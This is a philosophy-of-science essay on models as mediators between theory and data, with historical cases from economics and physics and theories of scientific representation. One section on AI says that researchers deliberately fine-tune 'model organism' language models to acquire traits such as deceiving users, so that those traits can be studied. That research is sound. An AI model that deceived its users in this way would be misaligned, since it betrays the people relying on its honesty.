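# Toy models and model organisms as mediators between theory and data

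## Scientific models that depend only partly on theory and data

A scientific model is anything that people study to learn about something else. It may be an equation, a machine, an animal or a computer program. Engineers put a small wooden car in a wind tunnel to learn about the air resistance of a real one, and biologists breed fruit flies and mice to learn about human bodies. AI researchers now train very small networks to learn about large ones, and train language models to misbehave in order to learn how misbehaviour might arise by accident. Philosophers call the thing a model stands in for its "target", and reasoning from the model to the target "surrogate inference". All these practices raise the question of why a finding about the model should hold for the target.

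Much of the modern discussion goes back to *Models as Mediators*, a 1999 collection edited by the philosopher Margaret Morrison and the historian of economics Mary Morgan. Their own chapter, the second, *Models as mediating instruments* (Morgan and Morrison, 1999), argues that scientists can use models to explore both theory and the world because models are partly independent of each.

This went against the usual view that models are subordinate to theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* distinguishes two versions of that view. On the "syntactic" view, a theory is a set of sentences in a formal language, and a model is whatever makes those sentences true. If the mathematics of the kinetic theory of gases is true of billiard balls, the billiard balls are a model of the theory. Rudolf Carnap thought such models might help in teaching but were otherwise dispensable,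 since the theory already contained all the information. On the "semantic" view, a theory is a family of structures rather than sentences, and each structure is a model. This makes models more important, but they still have no role apart from a theory. In a more everyday version, a model is a theory simplified enough to make the calculations possible.

Some well-known models fit none of these descriptions. The Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, came from common-sense assumptions and differential equations, without a theory of predation. Even where a good theory exists, scientists cannot derive models from it automatically. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, another contributor to the 1999 book, made this point by saying that theories are not vending machines.

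### Building a model of the business cycle

The four parts of Morgan and Morrison's account cover how scientists construct models, how models function, how they represent, and how people learn from them. Construction comes first because models become partly independent of theory and data when they are built. Their collection includes *Built-in justification*, a detailed study by the economist Marcel Boumans of how the first mathematical models of the business cycle, the swing of an economy between boom and slump, were constructed.

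Economists in the early 1930s had no theory that would yield such a model. Equilibrium theory described economies at rest, and they wanted to explain movement. Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist trained in physics, began with a single industry. When ships are scarce, freight rates rise and owners order more ships, but a ship takes about two years to build. The growth of the fleet today therefore depends on how scarce ships were two years ago. Let x(t) be the amount by which the fleet is above or below its normal size, θ the building time, and *a* the strength of the owners' response. Then the rate of change of x is

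x′(t) = −a · x(t − θ)

The rate of change of a sine wave is another sine wave, running a quarter of a cycle ahead. Turning the original wave upside down and delaying it by a quarter of a cycle gives the same result. So a steady wave solves the equation when θ is a quarter of the cycle and a × θ equals π/2, or about 1.57. With a building time of two years, the cycle lasts eight years, roughly the length Tinbergen wanted to explain.

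Tinbergen took from theory the idea that supply responds late to prices, and from observation the two-year building time and the eight-year cycle that the model had to reproduce. He used mathematics familiar from the physics of oscillations. He had also tried adding other terms with their own economic meanings, such as one for speculation, but got cycles of the wrong length or implausible building times. Theory and data both limited which equations he could use, but the equation he chose did not follow from either.

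Boumans lists the ingredients of a model as theoretical ideas, policy views, mathematical concepts and techniques, metaphors and analogies, "stylised facts" (broad regularities stated without detail) and data. Boumans's *How Economists Model the World into Numbers* (2004) compares building a model to baking a cake without a recipe. The cook knows the main ingredients and how a cake should look and taste, and keeps trying. The modeller uses mathematics to blend the ingredients, which can't be separated afterwards.

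Metaphor may seem the odd item on that list, but it did real work in the next round. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki presented a cycle model of a whole economy in 1933, and solved it by turning it into Tinbergen's shipbuilding equation. Kalecki considered only those values of the parameters at which the cycle neither dies away nor explodes. Ragnar Frisch, a Norwegian, objected to any model of this sort. A perfectly steady cycle needs a parameter to have one exact value, and, as Boumans and Herfeld, in *Progress in Economics*, report, Frisch held that no empirical quantity is ever exactly equal to a precise number. Frisch's own model of 1933 let the cycle die away and kept it going with random shocks. The picture behind it was a rocking horse that somebody keeps hitting, an image Frisch credited to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. In symbols,

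y(t) = Σ Q(t − tₖ) · eₖ

where eₖ is the size of the shock at time tₖ and Q is the fading swing that a single shock sets off. Production, y, is the sum of all the fading swings. The rocking horse split one problem into two: how an economy responds to a push, and where the pushes come from.

Boumans concludes that part of a model's justification is built in, because economists use some of the facts to build the model rather than waiting to compare the finished model with them. That is a fair description of the practice, but it justifies the model less than it seems to. If an economist adjusts a model until it gives an eight-year wave, the wave is no longer evidence for the model. Waves are also easy to produce. In 1927 the Russian statistician Eugen Slutzky took random digits from a government lottery loan, calculated a ten-term moving sum, and got more or less regular waves from a model that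 included nothing about the economy.

### Why partial independence might matter

Morgan and Morrison compare a model's partial dependence on theory and data to correlation in statistics. They argue that two things teach us nothing about each other if they agree perfectly or not at all. A statistician would object to the claim about perfect agreement, because perfect correlation lets you predict one thing from the other without error. The comparison works only if "teach" means "add something new". A model that only restated the theory or copied the data would add nothing new, so a model needs some independence from both to produce surprises.

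Morgan and Morrison place models outside the line that people naturally picture between theory and the world. A model on that line would be theory made more concrete or data made tidier, so it would contain only what theory and data supply. But Frisch's rocking horse came from neither economic theory nor economic statistics.

The economist Paul Anand's review *A manual of model behaviour* (Times Higher Education, 2000) praises the book's case studies but finds its central claim, that independence is what allows models to mediate, "more often stated than argued for". Anand has a point, because independence can come from a modeller's mistake, or from an assumption made to keep the algebra short, as easily as from insight. Slutzky's lottery digits were almost completely independent of economic theory. At most, partial independence makes it possible to learn something new from a model, but it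 does not ensure that what one learns is true of the target.

### Instruments for finding things out

Morgan and Morrison treat models as instruments, and they contrast two kinds. A hammer is separate from the nail and the wall it joins, and a carpenter learns next to nothing about either by using it. A thermometer is also separate from the water it stands in, but people use it to learn about the water. Models can do both sorts of job. Scientists use them to explore theories, make measurements, design things and intervene in the world. When scientists measure gravity with a pendulum, good apparatus makes the figure precise, while a good model of how real pendulums depart from ideal ones makes it accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the φ⁴ model in physics as an example of a model used to explore theories. Nobody thought it described anything real, but physicists studied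 it at length because it was simple enough to give them a feel for quantum field theories in general.

Morgan and Morrison call models instruments, but they are not instrumentalists. Instrumentalism is the view that scientific theories are devices for making predictions, and that we need not ask whether they are true. Morgan and Morrison differ because, in the third part of their account, a model represents some aspect of the world, of a theory, or of both at once. We can learn from a thermometer in the same way, because its mercury represents the temperature of the water. A model need not be a likeness, and it may represent only a small part of its target, as Ludwig Prandtl's water tunnel did for air flowing past a wing. Philosophers still disagree about the separate question of how one thing comes to represent another. *Representation and Artefactualism*, a 2026 paper, tries to reconcile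 those who explain models through representation with those who regard them first of all as artefacts.

The last part is learning, and here the claim is that people learn little by looking at a model and a good deal by building and manipulating it. Tinbergen's failed equations are an example of learning by building. For manipulation, take the model of national income that the American economist Paul Samuelson published in 1939:

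Y(t) = 1 + α(1 + β) · Y(t − 1) − αβ · Y(t − 2)

Y is income in a given period, α is the share of extra income that people spend, and β is how strongly investment responds when spending grows. Samuelson worked through the possible values of α and β and found four kinds of behaviour that few readers would see from the equation alone. Income can settle smoothly towards a fixed level, swing around it ever more weakly, swing ever more widely, or grow without limit.

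### From the model to its target

Samuelson's four kinds of behaviour are facts about an equation, and they would hold even if no economy had ever existed. Claiming that the American economy of 1939 belonged with the weakening swings requires a further step, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as translating knowledge about the model into knowledge about the target. This step can be hard even when the model is a faithful copy. For example, a ship's water resistance is related to that of its 1:100 scale model in a complicated nonlinear way, not by a factor of 100, and engineers had to work out that relation separately.

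Morgan and Morrison explain how people can learn from models, but they offer no test for when a lesson carries over. Knuuttila (2011), in *Modelling and representing*, calls their insight about building and manipulating "somewhat underdeveloped", and warns that a model's assumptions often do much more than isolate a few causes and hold everything else still, as an experiment does. They set up the whole situation so that the mathematics will be manageable. The result may then depend on the model as a whole, with no easy way to tell which assumption produced it. Frisch could identify the assumption that kept Kalecki's cycle going, but in a bigger model nobody may be able to do this. Modelers therefore have to justify carrying a result over case by case, using what they put into the model, what they found when they changed it, and what they know independently about the target.

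### Neural networks, toy models and model organisms

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, which may encode an image or text, and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The numbers the layers produce along the way are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed once the network is in use. A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment.

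Nobody chooses the weights by hand. In training, a computer starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. This error is called the loss, L. The computer then moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this a great many times. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance to make a language model answer politely or write in one company's style. The engineers choose the data, the loss and the layout of the layers, but they do not design the calculation that results. They can read off every weight and every activation and still not know how the network arrives at its answers, which is why they turn to simpler stand-ins for a thing they made themselves.

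In most sciences, a toy model is very simple and heavily idealised, like Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. In AI research, the term usually means a tiny network trained on artificial data. Because the researchers created the data, they know what there was to learn and can check what the network did with it. The aim is normally to understand a much larger network, often a language model.

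"Model organism" has two meanings. In biology, it is a species, such as the fruit fly, that scientists study to learn about other species. In a 2023 proposal, AI safety researchers borrowed the phrase for a language model that they deliberately give a trait, such as a habit of deceiving its users, in order to study that trait. They often instill the trait by fine-tuning. AI engineers call any trained network a "model", but a language model is a scientific model only when somebody uses it to learn about another system.

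## The pendulum, Prandtl's water tunnel and the London equations

Physics is a harder test of partial independence than the business cycle, because physicists often have a good theory of what they are modelling. A model of a pendulum comes almost entirely from Newton's mechanics. Ludwig Prandtl's 1904 model of air or water flowing past a solid body draws more on observation. Philosophers have argued since 1995 over whether Fritz and Heinz London took their 1935 equations for superconductivity from theory in any useful sense.

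### A pendulum and its corrections

A weight on a string swings with a period T that depends on the length of the string, L, and on the strength of gravity, g. A physicist who wants to know g can therefore time the swings and work backwards. Newton's second law gives an equation in which the pull towards the middle depends on the sine of the angle. For small angles the sine is almost equal to the angle itself, and with that substitution the answer is simple:

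T = 2π√(L/g), and so g = 4π²L/T²

No real pendulum quite fits this formula, which assumes a weightless string, a bob with no size, no air and a very small swing. The sine of an angle is always a little less than the angle, so a real pendulum feels a slightly weaker pull and takes slightly longer. If θ is the largest angle of the swing, in radians, then to a good approximation

T = 2π√(L/g) · (1 + θ²/16)

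For a one-metre pendulum released at 10 degrees (0.175 radians), the correction for amplitude adds 0.19 per cent to the period, about four thousandths of a second. Because g is inversely proportional to the square of the period, a physicist who leaves the correction out gets a value about 0.4 per cent too low, 9.77 metres per second squared instead of 9.81. A more precise stopwatch would not remove this error. Smaller errors remain even with the correction. If the bob is a brass ball six centimetres across, its size lowers the result by roughly another 0.04 per cent, and the buoyancy of the air lowers it by about 0.01 per cent.

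In "Models as autonomous agents", a chapter of the 1999 book, Morrison used the pendulum to show that accuracy comes from such corrections to the model. Ten years later, Morrison concluded that the model functions as a measuring instrument. The philosopher Florian Boge, in *Models: Measuring or Cognitive Instruments?* (2025), objects that physicists may need something to make a measurement without it being what they measure with. A measuring instrument has to respond physically to what it measures. Suppose a clairvoyant physicist knew a system's state in advance and turned a dial by hand to match. The dial would always show the right value, but it would still be a poor instrument because the system did not move it. The θ²/16 correction does not respond to the pendulum either. It is part of people's reasoning about the clock and the ruler. Boge seems right, though Morrison's point about accuracy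 doesn't depend on whether the model is a measuring instrument.

The pendulum is a weak example of independence from theory, because physicists derive each correction from mechanics they already accept. But they need to know the apparatus, as well as Newton's laws, to determine which corrections matter for a particular ball and string.

### Two theories for one flow

Around 1900, theorists in fluid mechanics had good equations but could do little with them. The Euler equations describe a fluid without internal friction, or viscosity, and mathematicians could solve them for some shapes. But in 1768 Jean le Rond d'Alembert had noticed that they imply no resistance on a body moving steadily through an endless fluid, which contradicts everyday experience. The Navier–Stokes equations include friction, but nobody could solve them for most practical flows. Heidelberger (2004), in *Models in Fluid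 Dynamics*, repeats a joke by the chemist Cyril Hinshelwood that the field was divided between engineers who observed what could not be explained and mathematicians who explained what could not be observed.

The trouble was puzzling because friction in air and water is slight. The Reynolds number, Re = UD/ν, compares a fluid's inertia with its friction, where U is the speed of the flow, D the size of the body and ν the viscosity divided by the density. Re is very large for many engineering flows, but friction still matters at the body's surface. A real fluid sticks to a solid wall, although the Euler equations, which leave out friction, let it slide past freely. The fluid's speed must therefore fall to zero at the wall, however small the viscosity, and friction is considerable where the speed falls over a very short distance.

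In 1901 a machine factory put Prandtl, then a young engineer, in charge of inspecting a system that sucked shavings and dust away from workbenches. The system lost pressure where narrow tubes opened into wider ones and the air came away from the wall. Prandtl fixed the tubes but, as the historian Michael Eckert recounts in *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany* (2017), kept wondering why a flow should leave a wall. To find out, he built a water channel and watched vortices detach from curved bodies, using flakes of mica in the water to make the motion visible.

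Prandtl's observations in the water tunnel suggested treating the fluid as two regions. Friction matters in a thin layer next to the surface, now called the boundary layer, and outside it the fluid moves almost as if it had no friction. When the pressure rises along the surface, the slowed fluid in the layer has too little energy to keep moving forward. It turns away from the wall and carries its rotation into the stream. Prandtl tested this explanation by cutting a slit in a hollow cylinder where the flow separated and sucking the layer in through it. The flow then stayed attached. The result was only qualitative, but it was better evidence than photographs of vortices because Prandtl had changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

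The division let Prandtl use both theories. The Euler equations cover the outer flow and give the pressure p along the surface. Inside the layer Prandtl kept a reduced form of the Navier–Stokes equations. For a steady flow in two dimensions, with x measured along the surface and y away from it,

u ∂u/∂x + v ∂u/∂y = −(1/ρ) dp/dx + ν ∂²u/∂y²

Here u and v are the speeds in the two directions and ρ is the density. The left side is the fluid's acceleration, and the right side contains the effects of pressure and friction. In a thin layer the speed changes much faster across the layer than along it, so Prandtl dropped the friction term for changes along x. Without that term, one can solve the resulting boundary-layer equations step by step, starting at the front of the body and working downstream, whereas the full equations have to be solved for the whole flow at once, as the aerodynamics curator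 John Anderson explains in Physics Today (2005).

A rough argument gives the thickness of the layer. In a time t, friction spreads sideways through a fluid by a distance of about √(νt). Fluid that has travelled a distance x along a plate at speed U has been there for a time x/U, so the layer should be about √(νx/U) thick. This equals x/√Re if the Reynolds number is calculated with x as the length. The full solution for a flat plate, which Prandtl's student Heinrich Blasius worked out in 1907, supplies the missing factor. Up to the point where the speed is within one per cent of its outer value, the thickness is

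δ ≈ 5x/√Re

For air, ν is about 0.000015 square metres per second. If the air flows at 10 metres per second, Re is about 330,000 half a metre along the plate. Its square root is about 580, so the layer there is a little over 4 millimetres thick.

That figure holds for smooth, or laminar, flow, but Prandtl's model also came to explain an unexpected effect of turbulence. In 1912 Prandtl's group in Göttingen found that its drag values for spheres disagreed badly with those of Gustave Eiffel in Paris, and suspected that Eiffel had left out a factor of two. Eiffel repeated the tests and found that the drag coefficient drops suddenly above a certain air speed. Prandtl explained the drop by supposing that the boundary layer had become turbulent. A turbulent layer draws in fluid from the wake, so it stays attached to the sphere longer and leaves a smaller wake. In 1914 Prandtl fixed a thin wire around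 a sphere to set off the turbulence early, and smoke showed that the wake shrank. Without some model of this kind, probably no one would have tried to reduce the drag on a ball by adding an obstacle to it.

*Energy dissipation caused by boundary layer instability at vanishing viscosity* (2017) notes, however, that the laminar theory breaks down at sufficiently high Reynolds numbers in practically all flows of interest, where measured forces no longer shrink as the theory requires. Georg Fuhrmann, one of Prandtl's assistants, had met a milder form of the problem when testing model airships. Frictionless theory matched the measured pressures closely at the front but failed to varying degrees at the stern, where the flow separates. Prandtl's model at least explained where this mismatch should appear.

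On Morrison's reading, the water channel was decisive because nothing in the equations implied two regions. Heidelberger agrees that Prandtl did not deduce the model from the Navier–Stokes equations, and observes that Prandtl argued for the layer's existence before fitting it to the equations. But Eckert mentions two facts that suggest a larger role for theory. George Stokes and Lord Kelvin had discussed "surfaces of discontinuity" in fluids decades earlier, and Prandtl obtained the boundary-layer equations by cancelling terms in the Navier–Stokes equations. Prandtl could not have written the boundary-layer equations without the theory, but needed the idea of two regions to know which terms to cancel.

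### The London equations

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. In an ordinary wire an electric field keeps a steady current going. In a superconductor a current persists with no field at all, so physicists in the early 1930s tried an equation in which the field makes the current grow:

Λ dJ/dt = E

J is the current density, E the electric field and Λ a constant of the material. If E is zero, J stays as it is. Combined with Maxwell's equations, the standard theory of electricity and magnetism, this "acceleration equation" leads to a result about the magnetic field H inside the metal:

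λ² ∇²(dH/dt) = dH/dt

The symbol ∇² measures how a quantity curves from place to place, and λ = c√Λ, where c is the speed of light, is a length of about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. In the solutions, any change in the magnetic field dies away within a few λ of the surface, so the field deep inside never changes. A metal that was in a magnetic field when it became superconducting should therefore keep that field permanently "frozen in", and until 1933 most physicists thought that experiments had confirmed this.

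Then Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld cooled tin and lead in a magnetic field and found the field pushed out. The old equation allows a field of zero as one possibility among many, depending on what was there before cooling. In 1935 the Londons made it the only possibility. They removed the time derivatives and proposed as a basic law

λ² ∇²H = H, or in terms of the current, ∇ × (ΛJ) = −H/c

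where ∇ × measures how the current circulates around a point. Now the field itself dies away, as e^(−x/λ) at a depth x, and at five times λ less than one per cent of it is left.

Cartwright, Shomar and Suárez (1995) argue in *The tool box of science* that this step is a counterexample to what they call the theory-driven view of models. On that view, physicists start from an idealised theoretical model and improve it with corrections that the theory itself justifies, much as they do with a pendulum. The Londons could have added such a correction to the acceleration equation, or changed a physical assumption in its derivation. According to Cartwright and colleagues, they instead picked out the solutions that matched Meissner's result, a choice that looks ad hoc from the standpoint of electromagnetic theory. The three philosophers concluded that this kind of model building is independent of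 theory "in methods and aims". Suárez later added, in the 1999 book, that the Londons were guided by the local knowledge that a superconductor is a kind of diamagnet, a material whose internal currents oppose an applied magnetic field.

Steven French and James Ladyman replied in 1997 that theory had done much more than this. They saw the Londons as revising a theory that their opponents thought had been left behind. The Londons' derivation uses Maxwell's equations throughout. It also keeps an equation from the old model, relating the rate of change of the current to that of the magnetic field, because experiments supported it, and this equation follows from the new model too. French and Ladyman also thought that Meissner's discovery had changed the guiding analogy from permanent magnets to diamagnets, so that the Londons could borrow from the existing theory of diamagnetism.

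In reply, Suárez and Cartwright (2007) explained in *Theories: Tools versus Models* that when they denied that models derive from theory, they meant the new model was not already contained in the theory. They accepted that theory had helped as a tool, and they regretted that models do not derive from it. Bueno, French and Ladyman (2012) objected in *Models and structures* that borrowing informed by theoretical considerations is hardly independent of theory in its methods. A few months later, in *Empirical factors and structure transference*, they returned to the case and allowed that the remaining disagreement might be mainly philosophical.

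The dispute was also partly historical, and both sides had made mistakes about the history. The philosopher Jan Potters, in *Stabilization of Phenomenon and Meaning* (2019), went back to what the Londons wrote. They called Meissner's experiment "still very uncertain" and also relied on thermodynamic work by Cornelis Gorter and Hendrik Casimir, who had assumed that the magnetic field inside a superconductor is zero and found that they could then treat the change to superconductivity as reversible, like the melting of ice. Suárez's quotation from the Londons' paper stops just before the sentence about Gorter. The diamagnetic idea, which both sides placed at the start, appears only at the end of the 1935 paper, as a programme suggested by the new equations. The brothers warned elsewhere against taking it too literally.

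Potters concludes that the whole dispute is misconceived, because neither the experimental effect nor the meaning of the equations had settled by 1935. The evidence doesn't require so strong a conclusion. The corrected history still bears on the dispute, and it weakens both positions. Thermodynamics is as general as any theory in physics, so the Londons were not simply following the phenomenon. But French and Ladyman can no longer rely on the analogy that was supposed to guide the derivation.

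### How much independence is left

The Londons used theory at nearly every step, as Prandtl did, so the strong claim that their methods and aims were independent of theory fails. A weaker claim holds, that theory and data together narrowed the options without settling the choice, and Gorter's case is the best evidence for it. Gorter knew the same theory and experiments, and also held that the field inside a superconductor is zero, but still treated a superconductor as a perfect conductor that was also a perfect diamagnet. The Londons gave up perfect conductivity as the basic idea. Some physicists in Holland saw the London equations as only a small addition to the acceleration equation, setting the leftover constant to zero. Theory and data had also left Tinbergen with a choice about the shipbuilding equation.

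A model's independence from theory can be temporary. In the 1950s Saul Kaplun, Paco Lagerstrom and Milton Van Dyke developed a general method for joining an inner and an outer solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which let mathematicians derive Prandtl's boundary layer systematically. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity from the behaviour of electrons, and physicists can derive the London equations from their theory as an approximation. So "not derived from theory" describes what people could do at a certain date, and doesn't imply that the model and the theory are unconnected. A later derivation also doesn't show that anyone could have managed without the model in the meantime.

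The London equations still had to be tested against real superconductors. The Londons had built the expulsion of the magnetic field into their law, so Meissner's result could not count as a fresh test of it, just as the eight-year wave could not for Tinbergen's equation. One candidate for a fresh test was the exact depth to which a field penetrates, which David Shoenberg later measured. But the acceleration equation gives the same depth for a field switched on after cooling, so the measurement could only support what the two models shared. To tell them apart, physicists had to cool samples with the field already on, and repeat Meissner's experiment until the result was clear.

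## Hydraulic machines for the economy and how a model represents

Ludwig Prandtl used water to study the flow of air, which obeys the same equations. The American economist Irving Fisher used water to explain money, which is not a fluid. In 1949 the engineer and economist Bill Phillips unveiled a water machine that stood for a whole national economy. Morgan and Morrison held that models represent, but they did not settle how one thing comes to represent another. Phillips's machine is a good case for comparing answers to that question because it looks nothing like an economy.

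### Fisher's gold and silver

In the nineteenth century, several countries had a monetary system called bimetallism. The mint turned any amount of gold or silver into coin at a fixed ratio (in France, 15½ grams of silver to one of gold), and people could pay their debts in either metal. Critics said this could never last. People pay with whichever metal is cheaper, so the cheaper money drives the more valuable money out of circulation, a tendency called Gresham's law. Fisher (1911), in *The Purchasing Power of Money*, argued that bimetallism works under some conditions and fails under others, and used drawings of water in three vessels to work out what those conditions are.

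The left vessel holds gold bullion, the right one silver bullion, and the middle one coins. The higher the water stands in a vessel, the cheaper the metal. At first only the gold vessel is connected to the middle one. A new pipe from the silver vessel represents a law that opens the mint to silver. If silver is cheaper, its water stands higher, so it flows into the middle vessel and pushes gold back into the gold vessel, which represents people melting down their gold coins. A movable film keeps the gold and silver water apart.

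Some invented numbers illustrate the two possible results. Suppose the vessels have straight sides, equal widths and floors at the same height. Gold stands at 4 in its own vessel and in the coin vessel, and silver stands at 7 in its own. When the pipe opens, all three levels settle at 5. The coin vessel then contains two units of silver and three of gold, and both metals circulate at the same value. If silver had started at 22, it would have pushed all the gold out of the coin vessel. The gold vessel would then hold all eight units of gold, and silver would stand at 11 in the other two vessels, still cheaper than gold.

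After this immediate effect, the film can drift for years, because the higher price of silver encourages silver mining and the lower price of gold discourages gold mining. Fisher concluded that both metals can stay in circulation only if gold would be the cheaper metal with silver alone as money, and silver would be the cheaper metal with gold alone as money. Some range of legal ratios always satisfies this condition, so Gresham's law does not make bimetallism impossible.

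The French record fits that conclusion. From 1803 to 1850 the market ratio of silver to gold never differed from the legal ratio by much more than 4.8 per cent, and from 1851 to 1870 never by more than 2 per cent. After 1873, when France and its partners began to close their mints to silver, the gap reached 152.6 per cent. Before then the film had moved a long way. Silver had displaced nearly all the gold by 1850, and Fisher thought that only the discovery of gold in California had saved the system.

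Nobody could have learned about California from the vessels. Fisher also gave no measurements for their shapes, so he could show that the workable ratios have limits but not where those limits lie. He used arithmetic to estimate how long bimetallism might last. The world had about $5 billion of gold currency, so an extra $50 million of silver a year would take at least a century to displace it.

Fisher also had to make the water behave like money. The philosopher Mary Hesse had argued that scientists make discoveries by exploring the neutral properties of an analogy, those not yet known to match or differ. Morgan's 1997 paper on Fisher, *The Technology of Analogical Models*, adds that the negative properties, those known to differ, need attention too. For example, water from two pipes mixes but gold and silver coins do not, so Fisher added a film, which no ordinary water tank has, to keep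 the water from mixing.

### The Phillips-Newlyn machine

*Hydraulic Models of the Economy* (Conversable Economist, 2012) describes Fisher's hydraulic computer for finding equilibrium prices and quantities, which was a separate invention from his vessels for gold and silver. Phillips's machine, built with the economist Walter Newlyn, modelled the national economy. Farber's *Historical Echoes* (2012) recounts that the first one was at the London School of Economics and thirteen more followed. Users could cut taxes or increase the money supply and watch coloured water move through clear pipes. If they changed the settings too drastically, the water splashed onto the floor.

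A pump lifts the water to the top, and it runs down the middle as national income. Side channels draw off taxes, savings and imports. Further down, water comes back in as government spending, investment and exports. What reaches the bottom is total spending, which becomes income again when the pump returns it to the top. If Y is the flow of income, s the share that leaves through the side channels and A the flow that comes back in, the machine settles when as much water returns as leaves:

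sY = A, and so Y = A/s

If s is 0.4, an extra litre a minute through the exports valve raises income by 2.5 litres a minute, provided the other returning flows stay the same. In practice they change, because the machine also has a tank for "surplus balances", the money people hold beyond what they need for everyday payments. When the level in this tank falls, the interest rate rises, which reduces investment.

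The philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen made this machine their main example. *The Turn of the Valve* (Frigg and Nguyen 2017) begins with economists at the central bank of Guatemala in 1953, who want to know what will happen if an American company stops buying the country's chicle, the gum used in chewing gum. When they close the machine's exports valve, the flow of income falls, the surplus balances rise and the interest rate drops. The story is partly invented. The bank did buy a machine, but no public record shows what the bank did with it. The philosophical problem would be the same either way, since the economists only turned a valve in a system of pipes.

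Frigg and Nguyen say that any account of how a model represents its target must explain how people can reason from the model to the target. It must also allow for misrepresentation, because a bad model of Guatemala's economy is still a model of that economy.

### Similarity

Perhaps the most natural answer is that a model represents its target by being like it. The philosopher Ronald Giere held that scientists use a model by claiming it is similar to the target in certain respects and to certain degrees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* takes a standard example from Giere, the simple harmonic oscillator, which is an imaginary object subject to a single force, F = −kx, that pulls it back towards the middle. No real weight on a spring is exactly like this, but a physicist can claim one is close enough for small movements.

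Michael Weisberg, another philosopher, made the idea more exact in 2013 by counting shared and unshared features and giving each a weight. In a simplified form,

similarity = shared / (shared + only in the model + only in the target)

where each term is the total weight of the features of that sort. Suppose an economist gives a weight of 6 to what the machine and Guatemala share, such as income that falls when exports fall. The economist gives 1 to what only the machine has, and 3 to what only Guatemala has, such as changing prices. The score is 6/10, or 0.6. For someone who cares mainly about inflation, changing prices might weigh 9, and the score would drop to 6/16, or about 0.38. The score depends on what the model is for, as it should.

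Similarity does not make the machine a representation of an economy. Two Phillips machines are far more alike than either is like an economy, yet neither represents the other. Similarity is also symmetric, but Guatemala's economy does not represent the machine. Giere addressed this problem by adding the scientist's intentions, so that a model represents what somebody uses it to represent. This repairs the account, but now the user's decision makes the machine a model of Guatemala's economy, and similarity only helps to judge how good the model is.

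### Inference

Mauricio Suárez, who had argued alongside Nancy Cartwright that the London equations were independent of theory, proposed in 2004 to explain representation through its use in reasoning. On his inferential conception, A represents B only if people take A as standing for B, which Suárez calls A's "representational force", and A allows competent and informed people to draw specific conclusions about B. The machine meets both conditions, because the economists take it as standing for Guatemala and anyone who understands the labels can infer a lower interest rate from a closed valve. The conclusions don't have to be true, so the account allows for misrepresentation.

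Suárez wrote "only if" deliberately. He gave conditions that every representation meets, without saying what else representation involves. But this leaves the most puzzling part unexplained, because he assumes that people can draw conclusions about interest rates from the water in a hydraulic machine and doesn't say how.

Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), who favor the approach, also object to earlier versions of it. In *Scientific Representation*, they argue that these versions still depended on something other than inference, such as representational force or denotation (the relation between a name and its bearer). They define representation entirely through inference, so that a model represents a target if it yields scientifically justified answers to questions about that target. Sartori replies in *Smugglers of reference* that denotation is still needed to settle which system the answers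 are about.

Their definition also sets a higher standard than Suárez's. A model can still misrepresent its target, because a justified answer can be false, but a model with no justified answers does not represent the target at all. Views that tie representation to justification can therefore exclude a good deal of current science. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, a 2026 paper, draws on such views to argue that scientists who apply a generic neural network with few theoretical constraints have not met the conditions for scientific representation. It seems simpler to say that such a network may represent its target but that nobody has yet shown that it does so accurately, since a forecast can be wrong about Guatemala's economy only if it represents that economy.

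### Denotation, demonstration and interpretation

In 1997, R. I. G. Hughes described modelling as three steps. In denotation, the user lets parts of the model stand for parts of the target. In demonstration, the user works out what follows entirely inside the model. In interpretation, the user translates the result back into a claim about the target. With the machine, the economists let one pipe stand for Guatemala's exports and another for its income, close the valve and see where the water settles, then read the lower flow as lower income.

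Of the accounts so far, this one best explains why people build models. The economists choose what the pipes stand for, but the machine then determines how the water flows. Hughes wrote that a model has an "internal dynamic whose effects we can examine", which is close to Morgan and Morrison's claim that people learn from models by manipulating them.

Hughes did not offer the three steps as a strict definition. A demonstration produces a fact about water, which interpretation, the last step, is supposed to turn into a fact about Guatemala, but Hughes gave no general account of how much the result should change in that step. If the flow of income in the machine falls by exactly 7.3 per cent, the three steps don't determine whether the economists should expect income in Guatemala to fall by 7.3 per cent, by somewhere between 5 and 10 per cent, or just by some amount.

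### DEKI and the key

Frigg and Nguyen fill this gap with an explicit rule, the key. The name of their account, DEKI, stands for denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. In this account, a model is an object together with an interpretation, which assigns a meaning to some of the object's properties. For instance, water in one tank means idle money, and a litre means a certain number of pounds. With a different interpretation, the same pipes could be a model of students passing through schools and universities.

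A model in this sense need not have a target. The machine was a model of an economy before anyone applied it to a country, and Phillips built it partly for students who, like Phillips, were not expert mathematicians. It represents a particular target, on this account, if four conditions hold:

- The model denotes the target.
- The model exemplifies certain properties, meaning that it has them under the interpretation and that its users pick them out as relevant.
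- A key converts these properties into properties that the target might have.
- The user imputes at least one of the converted properties to the target, that is, claims that the target has it.

A paint company's sample card illustrates exemplification. The card is red and rectangular, but in a paint shop it is a sample only of red. Similarly, the machine is made of Perspex, stands about two and a half metres tall and needs a pump to work, but none of these features has any economic meaning. Users can change which features they treat as meaningful. The machines often leaked, and economists at first saw this only as a fault, but later began to interpret the lost water as money escaping into the black economy.

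This example of an inference uses invented readings. An economist declares that the machine stands for Britain, which makes it denote Britain. The interpretation includes a scale that Frigg and Nguyen use, in which one litre represents a trillion pounds. The economist opens the exports valve a little, waits for the water to settle, and sees the surplus balances fall from 3.0 litres to 2.8. Under the interpretation, the model now exemplifies a fall of £200 billion.

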